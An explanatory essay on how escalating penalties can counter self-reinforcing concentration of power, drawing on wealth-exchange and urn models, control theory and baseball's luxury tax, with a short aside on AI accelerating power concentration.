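# Penalty-based feedback against concentration of power: how it works and how it fails

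## Power that feeds on itself, and the parts of a penalty loop

In many social and economic systems, having power makes it easier to gain more. A rich family earns returns on its wealth, a large firm can outspend its rivals on research, and a ruling party can rewrite the rules of the next election. Power in these systems is self-reinforcing, and if nothing counteracts it, one or a few actors tend to end up far ahead of everyone else.

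One way to counter concentration of power is to penalize power itself and raise the penalty as the power grows. Examples include wealth taxes with rising rates, rules that require the largest banks to finance more of their lending with shareholders' money, and the "luxury tax" that Major League Baseball charges clubs with expensive rosters. Each is a penalty loop, a cycle in which someone measures an actor's power, imposes a penalty that increases with the measurement, and later measures again.

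### Positive and negative feedback

The idea of a loop comes from control engineering. Åström and Murray (2006), in a draft of their textbook, use "feedback" for any arrangement in which two systems influence each other. One of their early examples is the centrifugal governor of the 1780s, which kept steam engines at a steady speed. When the engine sped up, a pair of spinning balls swung outwards and a linkage closed the throttle. The engine then slowed and the balls came back together. Engineers call this negative feedback because the response opposes the change that caused it, not because they disapprove of it.

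Positive feedback adds to the change, and compound growth is the simplest example. Suppose two actors, A and B, each start with one unit of wealth, and A's wealth grows by 30% a year while B's grows by 20%. After one year the gap is small, with A at 1.3 units and B at 1.2. But each year A's 30% applies to a larger sum. After ten years A has 1.3^10, or about 13.8 units, and B has 1.2^10, or about 6.2, a lead of 2.2 to 1. After twenty years the lead is about 5 to 1, and it keeps growing by about 8% a year as long as the two rates hold.

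A penalty loop uses negative feedback to counter positive feedback. It is not guaranteed to work. Åström and Murray warn that badly applied feedback can make a system oscillate or even run away.

### Growth is not concentration

Over those ten years, the combined wealth of A and B rose from 2 units to about 20, and A's share of it rose from 50% to 69%. Only the rise in A's share is concentration. If both had grown at 30%, the total would have reached almost 28 units and each would still own half. A penalty that slowed both equally would make them poorer without making them more equal, so a penalty against concentration has to slow the leader more than everyone else.

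Growth in power is easily confused with concentration of power. Hazem's *The Problem of the Concentration of Power*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, treats concentration as exponential growth, in which power grows at a rate proportional to the amount already accumulated until some constraint checks it. The constraint may be a rival concentration of power or, ultimately, the finite supply of resources, which Hazem thinks can explain why empires and corporations rise and then decline.

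This is partly right, but proportional growth alone does not concentrate power. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes the point with national economies. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio will still be eight to one a century later. The gap widens only if the leader's *rate* is higher. A pulled away from B only because A had the higher rate from the start.

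In a strongly self-reinforcing system nobody needs that head start in rates, because the rate itself climbs with size. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k a constant. An economy that follows it grows, at any moment, at the rate kY, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Take k = 0.1 and starting sizes of 2 and 1. The two economies begin by growing at 20% and 10% a year. Four years later their sizes are 10 and about 1.7, and a lead of 2 to 1 has become a lead of 6 to 1, though both obeyed the same law throughout. (In year five the formula sends the larger economy to infinity, so no real economy could follow it for long.)

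Power can also concentrate completely without any growth. In *Mean field model of a game for power*, Karataieva, Koshmanenko and colleagues (2018) set out to model what the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, the tendency of scientists with a reputation to gain further recognition more easily than those without one. In their model, every player fights every other player and loses power in proportion to the average strength of the others. The players' shares of power are then rescaled so that they again add up to one. Strong players face weaker opposition on average, so they lose proportionately less.

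If all the players are fully willing to fight, a share grows in a round exactly when it exceeds the sum of the squares of all the shares. With three players at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that sum is 0.38, so only the leader's share grows, and one round moves the shares to about 0.54, 0.28 and 0.17. Karataieva and colleagues prove that when three or more players all start at different levels, the strongest ends up with everything. Holding back from conflict can change who wins. In the two-player version, a player half as willing to fight as the rival can win after starting with only a little over a third of the power. But holding back does not lead to sharing, because any state in which two players both keep some power is unstable.

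AI could both speed up the reinforcement and weaken the forces that have opposed it. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a developer whose AI systems take over AI research and build better systems, which then build better ones again, so that an early lead keeps growing. Until now, large undertakings have also needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. A LessWrong post with the same title points to soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could stall, and argues that AI agents could be far more loyal. Such resistance was a crude form of negative feedback, because a ruler who overreached risked losing the cooperation their rule depended on. None of this is certain. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the feedback in AI research may be weak, and Forethought takes seriously the objection that trailing developers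 can copy what the leader had to discover.

### Which kind of power

Hazem's essay defined power as control of resources, without elaborating. One reader found this inadequate and asked for a "strong attempt at an operational definition", meaning one that would tell an observer how to establish who has power and how much. A penalty loop needs such a definition because it acts on a number, and whoever builds the loop has to say where that number comes from.

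The word "power" has at least three senses. It can mean control of resources, such as money, land, computers or troops. It can mean influence over what others get, which is the capacity to make their lives go better or worse. A licensing official on a modest salary may have a lot of this influence. It can also mean the ability to reach many goals, which is the range of aims an actor could achieve if it pursued them. Max Weber's classical definition, which Karataieva and colleagues adopt, adds opposition by defining power as the ability to achieve one's aims when others are trying to prevent it. A broad definition that covers most of this is the capacity to get what one wants or to affect what others get.

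In practice, a person can have power in one of these senses and not in another. A central banker can change the mortgage payments of millions of households while owning very little, and a tax on personal wealth would not reflect that power.

### The parts of a penalty loop

The designer of a penalty loop has to choose five things: a measure, a schedule that converts each measurement into a charge, a payer, the timing, and an enforcer. Baseball's luxury tax, officially the Competitive Balance Tax, is a convenient example because all five are public.

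Major League Baseball's competitive balance tax is a response to a suspected cycle. Bloomberg Tax's *The MLB Competitive Balance Tax Reimagined* describes how small-market clubs win less, so they earn less, can pay players less, and win less again. The Los Angeles Dodgers, by contrast, collect $334 million a year from their regional television deal, according to *Baseball's competitive balance issue, explained* (2026), a column on the league's website. The same column reports that from 1998 to 2025 the five clubs with the highest payrolls averaged 89 wins a season and the five with the lowest averaged 74. The league has an incentive to emphasize these figures because it is campaigning for a salary cap, but a gap of 15 wins is hard to dismiss.

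The measure is payroll, so this is a penalty on control of resources. Even payroll can be calculated in more than one way. The league counts the average annual value of each contract, and CBS Sports' *Dodgers rack up record-smashing $169 million luxury tax bill* puts the Dodgers' 2025 payroll for tax purposes at $417.3 million. The club paid its players an estimated $347.0 million in cash that year.

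The schedule starts at a threshold, $241 million in 2025, and the rate then rises with the excess. It also rises with repetition. In 2021, Bloomberg Tax explains, a club paid 20% of its excess in the first year over the line, 30% in the second consecutive year and 50% from the third, and a single season below the line reset the count. Surcharges for large excesses come on top, and Spotrac's *MLB Team Tax Tracker* lists them as 12%, 45% and 60%. Applying these rates to the Dodgers' 2025 payroll reproduces the bill that CBS Sports reports:

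| Slice of payroll | Rate | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| $241m to $261m | 50% | $10.0m |
| $261m to $281m | 62% | $12.4m |
| $281m to $301m | 95% | $19.0m |
| $301m to $417.3m | 110% | $128.0m |
| Total | | $169.4m |

If the league had measured cash instead, the same schedule would have produced a bill of about $92 million. The choice between two defensible definitions of "payroll" changed one club's bill by about $77 million in one year.

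The payer is the club. The league has thirty clubs, and the Dodgers cannot register as two clubs with $209 million each to keep both under the threshold. Many other penalty loops have trouble with this kind of splitting.

Clubs pay the tax after the season ends. Front Office Sports reported that payments for the 2024 season were due on 21 January 2025, after the Dodgers had won the championship that their payroll helped them win. The tax can restrain a club during the season only because the club knows the tax rates in advance and calculates what it would owe before it signs a player.

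The enforcer is the league, acting through its commissioner, but the tax gets its authority from a labour agreement between the owners and the players' union. The clubs that pay the tax therefore help negotiate how much they pay. The agreement also expires. The latest one ran out on 1 December 2026, and CityNews' *MLB says it is locking out players* (2026) reported that the owners would lock players out until the two sides reached a new deal.

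Blum (2026), in *MLB owners propose a salary cap for the first time*, reports a feeling among clubs that the tax has had little or no effect on the Dodgers and the New York Mets in recent years. Each extra dollar of salary costs a club $2.10 at the top rate, yet the Dodgers opened the 2026 season with a payroll of $415.2 million. Nobody knows what they would have spent without the tax. Of the nine clubs that paid the tax for 2025, three finished within $8 million of the threshold, which may be because the tax restrained their spending or may be chance.

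The tax proceeds do little to close the spending gap between clubs. After a small deduction, half of the roughly $403 million went to players' retirement accounts and half to the clubs that owed no tax, which received an average of about $9.5 million each. The gap between the highest and lowest spenders was $446 million.

In 2026, Milwaukee beat Tampa Bay in the first World Series since 1991 between two clubs from the bottom half of the payroll table. Payroll helps a club to win, but it is only an input, so a loop that penalises payroll can penalise clubs that lack the power to win championships and spare clubs that have it.

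### Penalties, caps, bans and one-off redistribution

A penalty discourages an actor from exceeding a limit but does not prevent it. Fortune's *Baseball's salary cap fight is 40 years in the making* (2026) says that the luxury tax makes high payrolls more expensive but does not stop teams from spending. A hard cap does stop teams from spending above a set limit. The cap the owners proposed in May 2026 would have limited payrolls to $245.3 million, about $170 million less than the Dodgers were spending, and forced eight clubs to cut their payrolls.

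Climate policy involves the same choice. *Prices versus quantities*, an overview of the subject, explains that a tax on emissions fixes the price of polluting and lets the amount vary, while a limit enforced through tradable permits fixes the amount and lets the price vary. Similarly, a designer who penalizes power knows what each extra unit will cost the actor but has to guess how many units the actor will buy anyway. A cap sets the maximum, provided that it holds, but the designer has to guess what maintaining it will cost and who will bear that cost. In baseball, the players expect to bear it. Their union's head, Bruce Meyer, objected that the owners wanted to cap salaries but not their own profits or the value of their clubs. An enforcer who can collect a tax may also be unable to impose a limit. The players' union had vowed never to accept a cap, and when owners last proposed one, in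 1994, the players went on strike for seven and a half months.

A ban forbids an activity in any amount. If a baseball league banned clubs from signing other clubs' free agents, even the club with the smallest payroll would have to obey. Bans suit acts that nobody should perform at all, but they are a poor way to limit accumulation, because some payroll, wealth or market share is harmless and even necessary, and only the excess is a problem.

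One-off redistribution changes what actors hold but not how they gain more. Suppose that after ten years, with A ahead of B by 2.2 to 1, a government pools their wealth and gives each of them half. If A's wealth still grows at 30% a year and B's at 20%, A will lead by 2.2 to 1 again ten years later. To keep them equal, the government would have to take about 7.7% of A's holdings every year, which would bring A's growth down to B's.

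## How strong the penalty must be to stop one actor taking everything

A charge of 7.7% a year is enough to keep A level with B because A's advantage in growth never changes. In a strongly self-reinforcing system, the advantage grows with the lead, so a fixed charge eventually becomes too small and the penalty must also rise with power. Several mathematical models have a threshold for how steeply it must rise. Below that threshold, the penalty may slow the leader or reduce the leader's share, but one actor still pulls away from all the others.

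### The threshold in its simplest form

Let s be an actor's share of whatever the actors are competing for. Suppose an actor's power grows at the rate a × s, where a is the reinforcement rate, so larger actors grow faster. Suppose also that a penalty lowers this growth rate by c × s, where c is the penalty rate. The actor's net growth rate is then (a − c)s.

An actor gains share only by growing faster than the total. The total grows at the average of all the actors' rates, weighted by their shares, and this comes to (a − c)H, where H is the sum of the squared shares. Each share therefore changes at the rate

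ds/dt = s(a − c)(s − H)

With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, H is 0.38. Set a at 0.5 a year and compare a penalty rate of 0.3 with one of 0.7:

| Share | s − H | Change per year if c = 0.3 | Change per year if c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.12 | +1.2 points | −1.2 points |
| 30% | −0.08 | −0.48 points | +0.48 points |
| 20% | −0.18 | −0.72 points | +0.72 points |

With the weaker penalty, the leader keeps gaining and ends with everything, because H is a weighted average of the shares and the largest share stays above it. With the stronger penalty, the three shares converge on a third each. If c equals a exactly, the penalty cancels the reinforcement but does not undo the concentration that has already happened, so the split stays at 50, 30 and 20.

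Whether the penalty works depends only on whether c exceeds a, not on the number of actors or the size of the lead. With a penalty rate of 0.49, one actor still eventually takes everything, but fifty times more slowly than with no penalty. The leader would gain only 0.06 points a year at first, which an enforcer with a few years of noisy data could easily mistake for success.

The share model is deliberately simple. It assumes that reinforcement and penalty both rise linearly with share, and that the penalty acts immediately and never saturates. It also leaves out luck, even though luck alone is enough to concentrate power.

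### Fair bets with one winner

The yard-sale model is a much-studied model of how wealth moves between people. Its rules are short:

1. Pick two people at random.
2. Set the stake at a fixed fraction of the poorer one's wealth.
3. Toss a fair coin, and give the stake to the winner.
4. Repeat with another random pair.

The players are equally skilled, none can lose more than they have, and total wealth stays constant. Yet if the game goes on long enough, one player ends up with practically all the wealth, which physicists call wealth condensation.

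This result is surprising. *Multiplicative Asset Exchange with Arbitrary Return Distributions* (2011) recounts that when Angle proposed exchange models of wealth in 1986, he attributed concentration to an explicit edge for the richer party. The yard-sale model has no such edge, only a stake that scales with the poorer player's wealth.

Suppose that a player has 100 and repeatedly bets 20% of their current wealth against someone much richer. If they win and then lose, their wealth rises to 120 and then falls to 96. If they lose first and then win, it falls to 80 and then rises to 96. Either way, the richer player gains 4. After 50 wins and 50 losses, the poorer player has about 13 left. Their *average* wealth over all possible sequences of wins and losses is still 100, because a few very lucky players win a great deal, but the typical player loses most of their wealth. The richer player stakes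 a much smaller fraction of their own wealth, so they can survive a long losing streak.

*Yard-Sale exchange on networks* (2012) identifies a range of odds in which the poorer player wins more than half the bets and makes a profit on average, but all the wealth still goes to one person. A very poor player's wealth is multiplied by 1 + f after each win and by 1 − f after each loss, where f is the fraction of it at stake. The player keeps their wealth from shrinking only if these factors multiply to at least 1 over a typical run of bets. That requires winning about 55% of the time at a stake of 20%, and about 63% at a stake of 50%.

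In *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model* (2014), Boghosian, Johnson and Marcq proved that the fair-coin game always ends this way. They used the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person has it all. From the equation that governs the distribution of wealth in a very large population, they derived the coefficient's rate of change, split it into two parts and showed that neither can be negative. The coefficient therefore never falls, and its limit is 1.

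A shorter argument shows why fair bets cannot lower the Gini coefficient on average. The coefficient is proportional to the average gap in wealth between two people, and a fair bet can widen that gap on average or leave it unchanged, but cannot narrow it. Suppose Carol is 50 richer than Dan and makes a fair bet of 20 with somebody else. Her lead over Dan becomes 70 or 30, which still averages 50. But if she is only 10 richer than Dan, she ends up 30 ahead or 10 behind, and the average gap grows from 10 to 20.

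This argument doesn't depend on how the players set the stake. That fits a more general result reported in *Equal opportunities lead to maximum wealth inequality* (2022), that condensation is the end state of every unbiased model in which people differ only in wealth, trade in pairs and share a fixed total.

### Redistribution against advantage

Now add a tax. At regular intervals everyone pays a fraction τ of their wealth into a pool, and the pool is then divided equally. The rate is flat, but the net burden is not. If τ is 2%, someone with ten times the average wealth pays 2% and gets back a tenth of that, for a net loss of 1.8%. Someone with average wealth breaks even, and someone with half the average gains 2%. A flat tax with an equal rebate is therefore a penalty that rises with wealth, up to a maximum of τ. (The rebate also rewards anyone who can pass as several people, a problem for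 a later section.)

Any positive tax rate prevents condensation in the fair-coin game, as Vazquez Von Bibow and Perotti note in *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025). A very rich player gains nothing on average from fair bets, so even a tiny net tax gradually shrinks their fortune.

Making the distribution fairly equal takes much more redistribution than preventing total concentration. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, solved the model numerically for a range of tax rates. Lowering the Gini coefficient from 0.50 to 0.25 took more than six times as much redistribution, and lowering it to 0.10 took another sixfold increase.

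Real bets also favour richer people, who tend to get higher returns on their investments and cheaper loans. Boghosian and his co-authors represented this by biasing the coin towards the richer player, in proportion to the difference in the two players' wealth. A number ζ (zeta) sets the strength of the bias and corresponds to the reinforcement rate, while τ corresponds to the penalty rate.

The critical point is where the two are equal. If τ is greater than ζ, nobody holds a noticeable fraction of the total in a large population. If τ is smaller, one actor, the "oligarch", ends up with a share of

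1 − τ/ζ

and everyone else divides the rest. With an advantage of 4% a year and redistribution of 3%, the leader's share is 1 − 3/4, or 25%. Cut redistribution to 1% and the share is 75%. Raise it to 4% and the oligarch disappears. Boghosian and colleagues found this formula numerically, to eight significant digits, and simulations with up to 512 players approached it as the number of players grew.

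An equation from Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, explains where the formula comes from. If L is the leader's share, then

dL/dt = L[ζ(1 − L) − τ]

The leader can win only what other people still own, so its gains shrink as L grows, while the tax keeps taking the same fraction. The leader stops growing when ζ(1 − L) falls to τ, at L = 1 − τ/ζ.

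Even a penalty that is too weak to stop a leader's rise slows it. By the same equation, a leader who starts with 1% of all wealth and has an advantage of 4% needs about 320 years to reach 12.5% if redistribution is 3%, and about 90 years if it is 1%.

In this equation τ is the rate that applies to the very richest, and what other people pay does not affect it. Suppose the advantage is 3%, and a government takes 5% from ordinary fortunes but 2% from the largest ones, perhaps because their owners have better lawyers. The 2% rate is below the threshold, so the leader's share tends toward a third.

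### Gradual and abrupt transitions

In this version of the yard-sale model, a penalty that is slightly too weak lets the leader take only a small fraction of the wealth. If τ is 5% below ζ, the leader ends up with 5%. In the share model, however, the leader's final share jumps from an equal part to everything as soon as c drops below a.

The yard-sale model also jumps when the odds depend only on who is richer, not on how much richer they are. Moukarzel, Gonçalves and colleagues (2007) studied this rule in *Wealth condensation in a multiplicative random asset exchange model*. At a stake of 20%, the jump happens when the poorer player wins 55% of the time, as calculated above. Many people keep some wealth if the poorer player wins slightly more often than that, but one person takes it all if the poorer player wins slightly less often.

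Boghosian and colleagues attribute the difference to how the advantage works between players of nearly equal wealth. When the advantage is proportional to the wealth gap, equal players have even odds, and the bias grows gradually as the gap widens. With fixed odds, even the smallest lead brings the full advantage. An enforcer can see the leader's share rising and correct the penalty in the gradual case, but has much less room for error in the abrupt one. A market in which second place earns almost as much as first is probably closer to the gradual case than one in which a narrow lead wins every contract, but I know of no test that would settle this from data.

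In a third model, a penalty below the threshold may achieve little. In *Power Accretion in Social Systems* (2019), Santalla, Koroutchev and colleagues placed players on a ring and let them bet power against their immediate neighbours. A player's chance of winning a round was proportional to the power they already had. With no tax, about a third of the players ended up with nearly all the power, each cut off from the other powerful players by neighbours who had too little power to bet.

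The researchers then added a flat tax with equal rebates. With 1,000 players and bets of 0.1% of a player's power, the tax had little lasting effect until it reached about 0.3%, when inequality almost disappeared. Between 0.05% and 0.2%, raising the tax made the outcome very slightly more unequal. The rebates may have kept weak players in the game, which let the strong continue competing through them. This slight increase in inequality did not appear on two-dimensional grids, so it may be specific to the ring.

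The threshold carried over to other layouts. It was roughly the size of the bet multiplied by the number of players in each round, which is three on a ring and five on a simple grid. So the more rivals each player can reach, the stronger the penalty has to be. When Santalla and colleagues let each player's tax rate vary at random by up to about half, the results were practically unchanged, because only the average rate counted. Errors that consistently favour the powerful would matter more, because they would not average out.

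Limiting who can deal with whom also changes the form concentration takes. Vazquez Von Bibow and Perotti ran the yard-sale model on random networks, in which each person trades only with a few others. They still found a threshold, but below it wealth gathered in local fortunes instead of a single global one.

### What a fit to real wealth data can show

These games have made-up rules, and the best evidence that they are relevant to real economies comes from Li, Boghosian and Li (2018). *The Affine Wealth Model* extends the yard-sale model to let people owe more than they own, as about 10.9% of American households did in 2016. Three adjustable numbers set the amount of redistribution, the advantage of the rich, and the depth of possible debt.

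Li and his co-authors fitted the model to ten rounds of the US Survey of Consumer Finances between 1989 and 2016, adding the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, whom the survey leaves out. For each round they compared the model with the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of wealth held by the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. The average error was below 0.16%. In every round the best fit was on the oligarchic side of the threshold, with the advantage of the rich greater than redistribution. In 2016, for instance, the advantage was 0.050 and redistribution was 0.036. The fitted oligarchy's share of national wealth ranged from 22% to 32%.

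This is an impressively close match for a model with three parameters, and simpler related models fit worse. It shows that the process could have produced the American distribution, but a quite different mechanism might produce the same curve.

In the fitted model, the "oligarch" stands for a vanishingly small group at the very top. No American household owns 30% of the country's wealth. The group's share of wealth also depends heavily on the model. When Li and colleagues fitted the 2013 data, the share was 8.3% in the version without debt and about 30% in the version with debt.

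The fit also assumes that each year's distribution had settled into a steady state, or at least that conditions were changing slowly, but the Gini coefficient rose from 79% to 86% over the period. The two parameters that matter most here are redistribution and advantage. Raising one has much the same effect as lowering the other, so their ratio is more reliable than either number alone. The gap between 0.036 and 0.050 therefore doesn't show that a wealth tax of another 1.4 percentage points would have ended American oligarchy, especially since the parameters measure redistribution per transaction in the model and no one has worked out how they correspond to actual tax rates.

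*The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (Polk and Boghosian, 2020) fitted the same model to fourteen European countries and found all of them close to the critical point. It also showed that near this point the shape of the top of the distribution depends on exactly how redistribution treats the very rich. An enforcer would therefore need data on the very rich to tell which side of the threshold a country was on, and those are the worst data available. Only about a sixth of countries collect reliable wealth figures in household surveys, and the American survey does not list any household worth more than $100 million.

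### When growth outruns size

The yard-sale models hold total wealth fixed, but letting it grow does not necessarily prevent condensation. *Mean-field theory of an asset exchange model with economic growth* (2021) describes a version in which people receive new wealth in proportion to their existing wealth raised to a power λ. Someone with a hundred times as much wealth gets a hundred times as much of the growth if λ is 1, and ten times as much if λ is 0.5. Condensation is avoidable only when λ is below 1, so the rich may get more of the growth than the poor, but less than in proportion to what they own.

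The same dividing line appears in urn models of competition for customers. Customers arrive one at a time, and each picks a company with a probability proportional to its attractiveness. Attractiveness depends on how many customers the company already has. In the case most relevant here, a company with k customers has an attractiveness of k^β, where the exponent β sets the strength of the reinforcement. A company's share of customers measures its power.

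Suppose two companies have 60 and 40 customers. If β is 1, the next customer has a 60% chance of picking the larger company, the same as its current share. If β is 2, the chance is 60² / (60² + 40²), or 69%, so the larger company's share tends to rise. If β is 0.5, the chance is about 55%, so its share tends to fall.

Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, set out what happens in the long run:

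- If β is above 1, one company eventually wins every new customer. The early customers largely decide which company it is.
- If β is exactly 1, shares settle down at lasting but random levels. Two companies that start with one customer each are equally likely to end up with any split.
- If β is below 1, all companies converge on equal shares.

If attractiveness is k multiplied by the logarithm of k, which grows only slightly faster than k, one company's share still tends to 100%, although its rivals keep winning occasional customers.

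Suppose that reinforcement has an exponent β of 1.5 and that the penalty divides the attractiveness of a company of size k by k^δ. The net exponent is then 1.5 − δ, so δ must be at least 0.5 to prevent monopoly and above 0.5 to bring the shares together. In general, δ must exceed β − 1 to bring the shares together. This is demanding because the penalty must keep growing as the company grows. In this example, a company a hundred times as large as its rival needs a penalty more than ten times as heavy, and one ten thousand times as large needs a penalty more than a hundred times as heavy. If the penalty stops growing at any fixed level, reinforcement outweighs it once the leader is big enough.

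A fixed handicap does not prevent a monopoly. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that when β is above 1, giving companies different built-in levels of attractiveness affects which one is likely to become the monopolist, but one of them still will. Suppose β is 2 and a regulator permanently halves the attractiveness of one of two companies in a large market. That company now needs to start with more than two-thirds of the customers, instead of more than half, to be the likely winner. If it starts with 60%, its rival will probably become the monopolist instead.

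A penalty strong enough to prevent monopoly can still leave one company permanently in the lead. In *A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (2023), Forbes describes a second boundary at an exponent of one half. Between one half and 1, the companies' shares even out, but their order eventually becomes fixed, so the same company stays in front. The lead keeps changing hands only at one half or below. Preventing a permanent leader therefore takes a stronger penalty than preventing a dominant one. Forbes also notes that real monopolies are usually less complete than those in the model, and that there is often more than one giant.

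### Control that centralises without collusion

Companies also own one another, but urn models treat them as separate rivals. Krause, Peixoto and Bornholdt (2013), in *Spontaneous centralization of control in a network of company ownerships*, simulated 30,000 companies that buy and sell each other's shares. They measured power by control, which passes down chains of ownership. A company that controls another also gains part of the second company's control over a third.

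The simulation alternates between two steps. First, each company's owners divide its shares in proportion to the control they already have, on the assumption that control brings buying power. Then the simulation generates random trades, where one company sells a stake and another buys one somewhere else. A trade is more likely to go through the more control it moves to companies that can use it. The companies don't plan for the long term or coordinate with each other.

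A tightly connected core of about 45 companies emerged when companies favoured advantageous trades, but no centre formed when trades went through regardless of their benefit. The core made up 0.15% of all companies and controlled about 57% of the network. The next 0.85% controlled another 25%. The core had direct holdings in only a third of all companies, so a penalty based on direct ownership would have missed much of its power.

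Real ownership data show a broadly similar pattern. An earlier study by Vitali and colleagues found that 0.5% of the owners they analysed controlled 80% of the network. Krause and colleagues treat the comparison as qualitative only. Their simulated companies are all alike and fully owned by one another, unlike real ones, and the simulation does not reproduce how many companies each owner typically holds. It also describes a network that has settled down, while the real economy keeps changing. The simulation shows that control can centralise without collusion, but it does not rule out that real companies collude as well.

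Krause and his co-authors conclude that antitrust rules aimed at collusion may achieve little, and that limiting indirect control may be more promising. Their results suggest that such limits would have to be strict. When they reduced the fraction of a company's control that passes to its owners from 50% to 20%, there was less control to inherit, but a core of 41 companies still formed and the rest had very little influence.

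## Delay, limits and overcorrection: what control theory adds

A penalty rate above the reinforcement rate is enough to prevent concentration of power only if the penalty acts immediately and can grow as large as necessary. Real penalties come late and have upper limits. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies feedback, has exact results on how late a correction can come, and how low its upper limit can be, before it fails to control the system. Both thresholds depend on how fast the system would run away without correction.

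*Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture by the control engineer Stein (2003), illustrates this point with sticks. A long stick is easy to balance upright on your hand, a shorter one is harder, and a very short one is impossible, because shorter sticks fall faster and human reactions don't speed up to match.

### A penalty that arrives late

Suppose two actors compete, and let x be the power that the first has accumulated beyond the second's, measured as control of resources. If x is negative, the second actor is ahead. Left alone, the lead grows at the rate a, which is the reinforcement rate here. An enforcer penalises whoever is ahead, with gain k, but acts on a reading that is T years old. The lead then changes at the rate

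x′(t) = a x(t) − k x(t − T)

Without the delay, this is (a − k)x, and any k above a shrinks the lead. With the delay, the enforcer goes on punishing a lead that has already disappeared. Take a = 0.5 a year and k = 1, and suppose the lead has been growing freely and stands at 1 when the penalties begin:

| Year | Lead if the delay is 1 year | Lead if the delay is 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
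| 2 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 0.3 | −3.8 |
| 8 | 0.1 | −1.4 |
| 10 | −0.2 | 7.9 |

With a one-year delay, the two actors take turns in front and the swings die away. With a two-year delay the swings grow, and after ten years the first actor is almost eight times as far ahead as at the start. (With no penalty at all the lead would have reached 148, so even an unstable loop can buy time.)

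On the border between these outcomes, the swings neither shrink nor grow, so x(t) = cos(ωt) for some frequency ω. Putting this into the equation and matching the cosine and sine terms gives two conditions:

a = k cos(ωT) and ω = k sin(ωT)

Squaring both and adding them gives ω = √(k² − a²). The first condition then gives the critical delay:

T = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

If k is greater than a, every lead dies away when the delay is shorter than a critical value, and some leads grow when it is longer. For a = 0.5 and k = 1, the critical delay is about 1.2 years. This classical result goes back to Hayes, and *Stability region and critical delay* (Nishiguchi, 2021) gives a new proof of it.

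A stronger penalty cannot rescue an enforcer who is too slow. Write θ for arccos(a/k). Then √(k² − a²) equals a tan θ, and the critical delay becomes

T = (1/a) × (θ / tan θ)

Any angle between zero and a right angle, measured in radians, is smaller than its tangent, so the critical delay is always less than 1/a. Raising k increases θ, which makes θ / tan θ smaller. For a = 0.5, the longest tolerable delays are:

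| Gain k | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | none, because the penalty is too weak |
| 0.6 | 1.8 years |
| 1 | 1.2 years |
| 2 | 8 months |
| 5 | 3.5 months |

A harsher penalty tolerates less delay because it moves the lead further before the enforcer can see the effect. By the time a reading shows that the two actors are level, the penalties already on their way will push the former leader far behind. A gentle penalty overcorrects less during the delay, but it is slow. Even with no delay, halving a lead takes about seven years at k = 0.6.

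At a growth rate of a = 0.5 per year, a lead doubles about every 17 months, and no gain works once the delay reaches two years. At a = 2 per year, the lead doubles about every four months, and the limit on the delay is half a year. In a strongly self-reinforcing system, a itself rises as the leader grows, so an enforcer who was fast enough at first can become too slow even if the delay stays the same. If a rises from 0.2 to 1 per year, the limit falls from five years to one.

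Many natural systems stay well inside the limit. *Dynamics of a Mathematical Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Population Model* (2017) applies the same equation to how the body regulates blood stem cells. With the growth and correction rates it uses for a healthy body, the delay could be about seven times longer before the cell count became unstable.

The limit of 1/a applies to penalties that are proportional to one past reading. An enforcer can do better by also considering how fast the lead was growing, which helps predict where it is now. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, proved that even the best fixed linear rule can tolerate only a limited delay if the same rule must also work for every shorter delay. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, give a formula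 for this limit, which is 2/a in this case. That would allow almost four years instead of two when a is 0.5, but Middleton and Miller warn that the rule they use to approach the limit may be too fragile for practical use. Rules that vary over time can in theory tolerate any delay.

Penalties may also arrive in instalments, some within months and others after years. *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (2014) proves that, for a broad class of such patterns, a feedback loop that is stable when every correction arrives after exactly the average delay is also stable when the corrections are spread around that average.

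### Past the point of recall

The delay equation lets the penalty grow in step with the lead, however large the lead becomes. Suppose instead that the penalty saturates, so that it can never remove more than M units of power a year. Even with no delay, the lead then changes at a rate of at least

a x − M

Once the lead x exceeds M/a, it keeps growing even under the maximum penalty M. If a is 0.5 and M is 10 units a year, that threshold is 20. A leader with a lead of 19 initially gains 9.5 units a year and loses 10, so the maximum penalty eliminates the lead in six years. If the lead is 21, the leader initially gains 10.5 units a year and loses 10, and after ten years of the maximum penalty the lead has grown to 168.

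Stein states the general rule that an unstable system with bounded control can be stable only locally, so it recovers from small disturbances but not from large ones. The same applies when the limit is on how fast a correction can change. In simulations of the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, small commands from the pilot caused no trouble. Larger commands made the control surfaces move at their maximum speed, and commands only slightly larger than those sent the aircraft out of control. A prototype of the Saab Gripen, another unstable aircraft, crashed while landing in February 1989, and press reports blamed the way its control program behaved when the control surfaces could not move fast enough. Baseball's luxury tax has a similar limit, because its basic rate rises only one step a year.

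Delay and saturation together are worse than either alone. If the enforcer needs T years to respond, an unpenalised lead grows by a factor of e^(aT) in the meantime. To stop it, the enforcer has to start responding before it exceeds

(M/a) × e^(−aT)

In the example, that means a lead of about 12 if the delay is one year and about 7 if it is two, even though the point of no return is 20. An enforcer who waited until the lead reached 15 might think there was still time to act, but it would already be too late.

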